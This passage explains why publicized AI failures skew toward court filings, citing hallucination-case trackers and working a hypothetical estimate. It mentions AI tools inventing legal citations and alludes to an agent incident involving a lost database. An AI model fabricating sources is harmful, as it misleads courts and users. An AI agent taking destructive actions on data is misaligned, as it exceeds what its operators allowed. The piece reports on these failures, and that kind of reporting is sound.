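Courts and journalists are much more likely to publicize an error in a court filing than one in a company's internal report. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check every citation, and they can easily prove that a cited case does not exist. The judge may then describe the error in a public ruling. An employer who finds a similar error can correct it quietly, and any reprimand usually stays in the employee's file.

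Charlotin's database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). Other lists count cases differently. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in the United Kingdom by including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026.

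These counts, including the 2,184 cases in Charlotin's database, also cover errors by many people who were not at work. The Guardian reports that most of the year's AI errors in court came from people without legal qualifications who represented themselves, often in employment tribunals.

Published cases can give a misleading impression of where AI failures happen. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI errors cause 10,000 failures in a year, 500 in court filings and 9,500 inside companies. If one in five court failures leads to a published ruling, but only one in a thousand company failures reaches the press, the public will hear of about 100 court failures and nine or ten company failures. Court filings would make up about 91% of the known failures but only 5% of all failures.

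Chance and embarrassment also affect which company cases become public. Deloitte's errors came out because an academic happened to know the authors, and the letters about the errors are public because the client was a government. Lemkin posted about his agent while he was still testing it. Amazon's employees spoke to a newspaper. A small company that loses a database, restores it the same afternoon and says nothing will not appear in any list of cases. Neither will an analyst whose finance department recovers a double payment and takes away her signing rights.
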